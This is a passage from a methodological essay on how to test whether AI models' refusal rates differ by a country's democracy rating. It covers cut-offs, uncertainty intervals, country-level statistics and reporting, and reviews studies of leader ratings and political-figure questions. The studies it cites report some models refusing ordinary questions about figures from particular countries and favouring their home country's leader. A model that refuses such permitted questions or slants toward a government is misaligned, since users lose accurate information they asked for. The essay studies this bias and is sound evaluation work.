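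The second index should also have its own data. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes indices with uncertainty estimates, but it takes its indicators from other datasets, including V-Dem's (*Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*). The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, from a private German foundation, uses its own experts but leaves out long-established democracies such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Its 2026 edition also stops at January 2025, according to a guide that the Congressional Research Service (2025) has since updated. The Human Rights Foundation's new Tyranny Tracker is another option. It classifies countries by qualitative thresholds instead of combined scores (Democracy Without Borders, *New “Tyranny Tracker” maps the world’s authoritarian regimes*), so it can help show whether a finding depends on an aggregation rule.

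**Shifting the cut-off** on Index 1 by five points in either direction reduces the gap to 17 or 18 points. If the groups are based on an index's published classes, the evaluator can move a whole class from one group to the other. Our World in Data lists five classes for the Bertelsmann index, four for EIU and three for Freedom House. Those in the middle, such as EIU's "hybrid regime", could reasonably go in either group.

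Dropping the disputed countries, D and E, returns the gap to 22 points, but the finding then covers only clear cases. The evaluator should define "disputed" by the labels alone, such as any country on which two indices disagree, because dropping countries whose refusal rates look odd would guarantee a tidy result.

The evaluator can also recompute the gap leaving out one country at a time. Under Index 1, the gap stays between 20.3 and 23.7 points whichever country is left out. Under Index 2, it ranges from 7.5 points without A to 16.8 without E. Changing the index halves the gap, even though the gap looks very stable under Index 1. Leaving out a country shows how much the result depends on that country, but it can't replace testing with another index because all the other labels stay the same.

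**Draw scores from the uncertainty intervals.** V-Dem's intervals, which reflect disagreement among its experts, make this possible. Suppose that Index 1 has 68 percent intervals of plus or minus 5 points. The evaluator draws a random score for each country from a bell curve around its published score, relabels the countries, recalculates the gap and repeats this 1,000 times. The chance that D falls below 50 is

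Φ((50 − 46) ÷ 5) = Φ(0.8), or about 0.79,

and the chance that E stays above 50 is the same. Both keep their labels in about 62 percent of draws, which gives a gap of 22 points. One of them changes groups in about 33 percent, giving a gap of 17 or 18 points. Both change in fewer than 5 percent, and the gap falls to 11.

Index 2 labels the countries exactly as in that last case. The intervals around one publisher's scores can therefore make another publisher's labels look very unlikely, so an evaluator who has sampled scores from V-Dem's intervals still needs a second index.

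For V-Dem scores, half the width of the 68 percent interval is a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation if the interval is roughly symmetrical. But drawing each country's score separately ignores errors that countries share. To test V-Dem's regime categories, the evaluator has to draw every indicator and index used in the classification rules, not just the main score. If the index is an explanatory variable, the draws add random error and flatten the slope, so they can't correct for the error already in the scores.

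**Treat countries, not prompts, as the independent cases.** There are 800 requests in each group. If the evaluator treats them all as independent, the 11-point gap under Index 2 has a standard error of about 2.1 points and looks beyond doubt. But the claim is about kinds of government, and there are only eight governments. The refusal rates have a variance of 153 in the restrictive group and 113 in the free group, so the standard error is

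√(153 ÷ 4 + 113 ÷ 4) = 8.2 points.

The gap is then only about 1.3 standard errors. A rank calculation like the one for the Oversight Board's ten countries gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03 under Index 1 and 0.34 under Index 2. Without D and E, the p-value is 0.10, the lowest possible with three countries in each group.

Elff and Ziaja had a similar problem. Their 1,070 observations included the same 157 countries year after year, so they analysed country averages and year-to-year changes separately. An AI evaluator can similarly average each country's answers before comparing the groups.

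### Reporting a result that changes

The evaluator should choose the main index before seeing any results and report its result first, followed by those from the other indices. The summary of the invented study could be: "The model refused 35 percent of requests about governments that both indices rate as restrictive and 13 percent about those that both rate as free. With all eight countries included, the gap is 22 points under Index 1 but 11 under Index 2, because the indices rate D and E differently."

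Reporting the size of the gap under each index is more useful than writing that the finding "holds across indices", which means only that both gaps are positive. Counting how many indices support a finding can also mislead, because the indices may share sources. If the gap changes direction under another index, the evaluator should drop the general claim and publish the results country by country.

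The reason for the change may also be worth reporting. Suppose D holds fair elections but prosecutes people for insulting the president, while E rigs its elections but tolerates satire. The model refuses often for D and rarely for E, which suggests its refusals follow limits on speech rather than unfair elections. The evaluator formed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other countries.

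### Doing without an index

Some designs avoid indices altogether, although each still depends on somebody's judgement.

An evaluator could group countries by observable facts, the kind that Little and Meng compared with experts' scores. One group could contain every country that jailed a journalist last year, or every country that convicted someone of insulting its leader. Readers can check such labels against court records. But the evaluator has to decide whether a blogger counts as a journalist, and whether one conviction in ten years means a country enforces its law against insulting the leader. A low count can also mislead, because a government that has already silenced its critics has fewer left to jail.

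A country's score also depends on which facts an index counts. The Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen built a democracy index from electoral competition and voter turnout alone. Venezuela's score on it rose considerably under Hugo Chávez, while its scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity all fell.

Evaluators can also compare a model's ratings of individual leaders without classifying their countries. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Volodymyr Zelenskyy on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They distinguish absolute bias, which compares one model's ratings of different leaders, from relative bias, which compares different models' ratings of the same leader. DeepSeek consistently rated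 Macron higher than Xi, so it showed no absolute bias in favour of China's leader over France's, but it rated Xi significantly higher than the other three models did.

The relative comparison doesn't require a score for China, because the facts about Xi are the same for all four models, but it can't show which model is right.

Choosing the leaders and explaining the pattern still require judgement. All four models rated both Trump and Putin unfavourably, so the ratings didn't simply follow the difference between democracies and autocracies. Six leaders are too few to show what the ratings did follow, even though the models took the survey 19,200 times in total. Because Chang and colleagues found little variation between runs, a study with sixty leaders and far fewer runs would be more informative.

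*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) covered many more people. The researchers asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported, and grouped the 156,486 responses by language and by the figure's country of birth. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often for figures born in China than for others. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often for figures born in Russia. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often for figures from the United States and other developed countries, so an evaluator who looked only at authoritarian countries would have missed this.

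A birthplace is easier to verify than a democracy score, but it puts officials and dissidents in the same group. A refusal to discuss the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, for example, counts the same as a refusal to discuss a minister. Noels and colleagues also used a language model to identify most refusals, and it sometimes counted a response as a refusal when the tested model said it didn't know the person. Overall, 3.3 percent of responses were refusals.

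The researchers needed a reference answer to find facts that models had left out, such as a crime that other models mentioned. They had no independent list of what an answer should include, so they expected a model to mention anything that at least 80 percent of the models with a valid answer mentioned. In English, only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had a crime-related accusation or credit that reached this level of agreement, compared with 102 of 408 from the rest of Asia.

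This rule treats what most models say as the standard, and refusals can change which models form that majority. Nine of the 14 entries come from American, French or Israeli companies. If all 14 answer, 12 have to agree, so those nine can't set the standard alone. If the three Chinese models refuse, only 11 answers remain, and 80 percent of 11 is 8.8, so the nine can set it alone. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by other models. Models that omitted more also tended to write shorter answers, which may explain some of the differences.

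Country experts can also judge the answers directly. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), one group of experts prepared short reference texts on 30 topics in 15 countries, and a second group scored the answers of eight free chatbots from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. This can catch problems that no country score would reveal. For instance, the chatbots described Romania's health system fairly well but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases behind much of the public's distrust.

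Average scores were above 4.1 for the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and at or below 3.88 for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. Egypt tied with Brazil for the highest factual accuracy, at 4.38, so the quality of the answers didn't simply follow political freedom. Dragomir and colleagues suggest that the amount of documentation matters more. Egypt's persecution of LGBTQ+ people, one of the two topics for Egypt, is well documented internationally.

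But the topics differed by country. British answers covered the National Health Service and immigration, while Indonesian ones covered the conflict in West Papua and "Jokowi clinging to power", a topic title that takes a side against the former president. A half-point difference between countries could therefore come from harder topics or stricter experts. V-Dem's experts also differ in strictness, and it uses vignettes and bridge coders to reduce the problem. A chatbot study could have every expert score a few of the same answers. Some of Dragomir and colleagues' evaluators also scored the reference texts, which might have helped, but the study reports only the chatbots' scores.

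### A reporting checklist

An evaluation that relies on an index should report:

- the claim, the construct behind it, and whether the evaluator chose the index before seeing the results
- the edition, year and exact variable, with each country's score and label
- the cut-off, the treatment of middle categories, and any countries without a label
- the number of countries in each group and the model's result for every country
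- the result under at least one other index, and any data the two indices share
- the results with other cut-offs and without disputed countries, and the range when leaving out one country at a time
- the share of draws in which the conclusion holds, if the index has uncertainty intervals
- any funding links between the index's publisher and the developers of the models
- the prompts and raw answers, so that someone who rejects the labels can apply different ones
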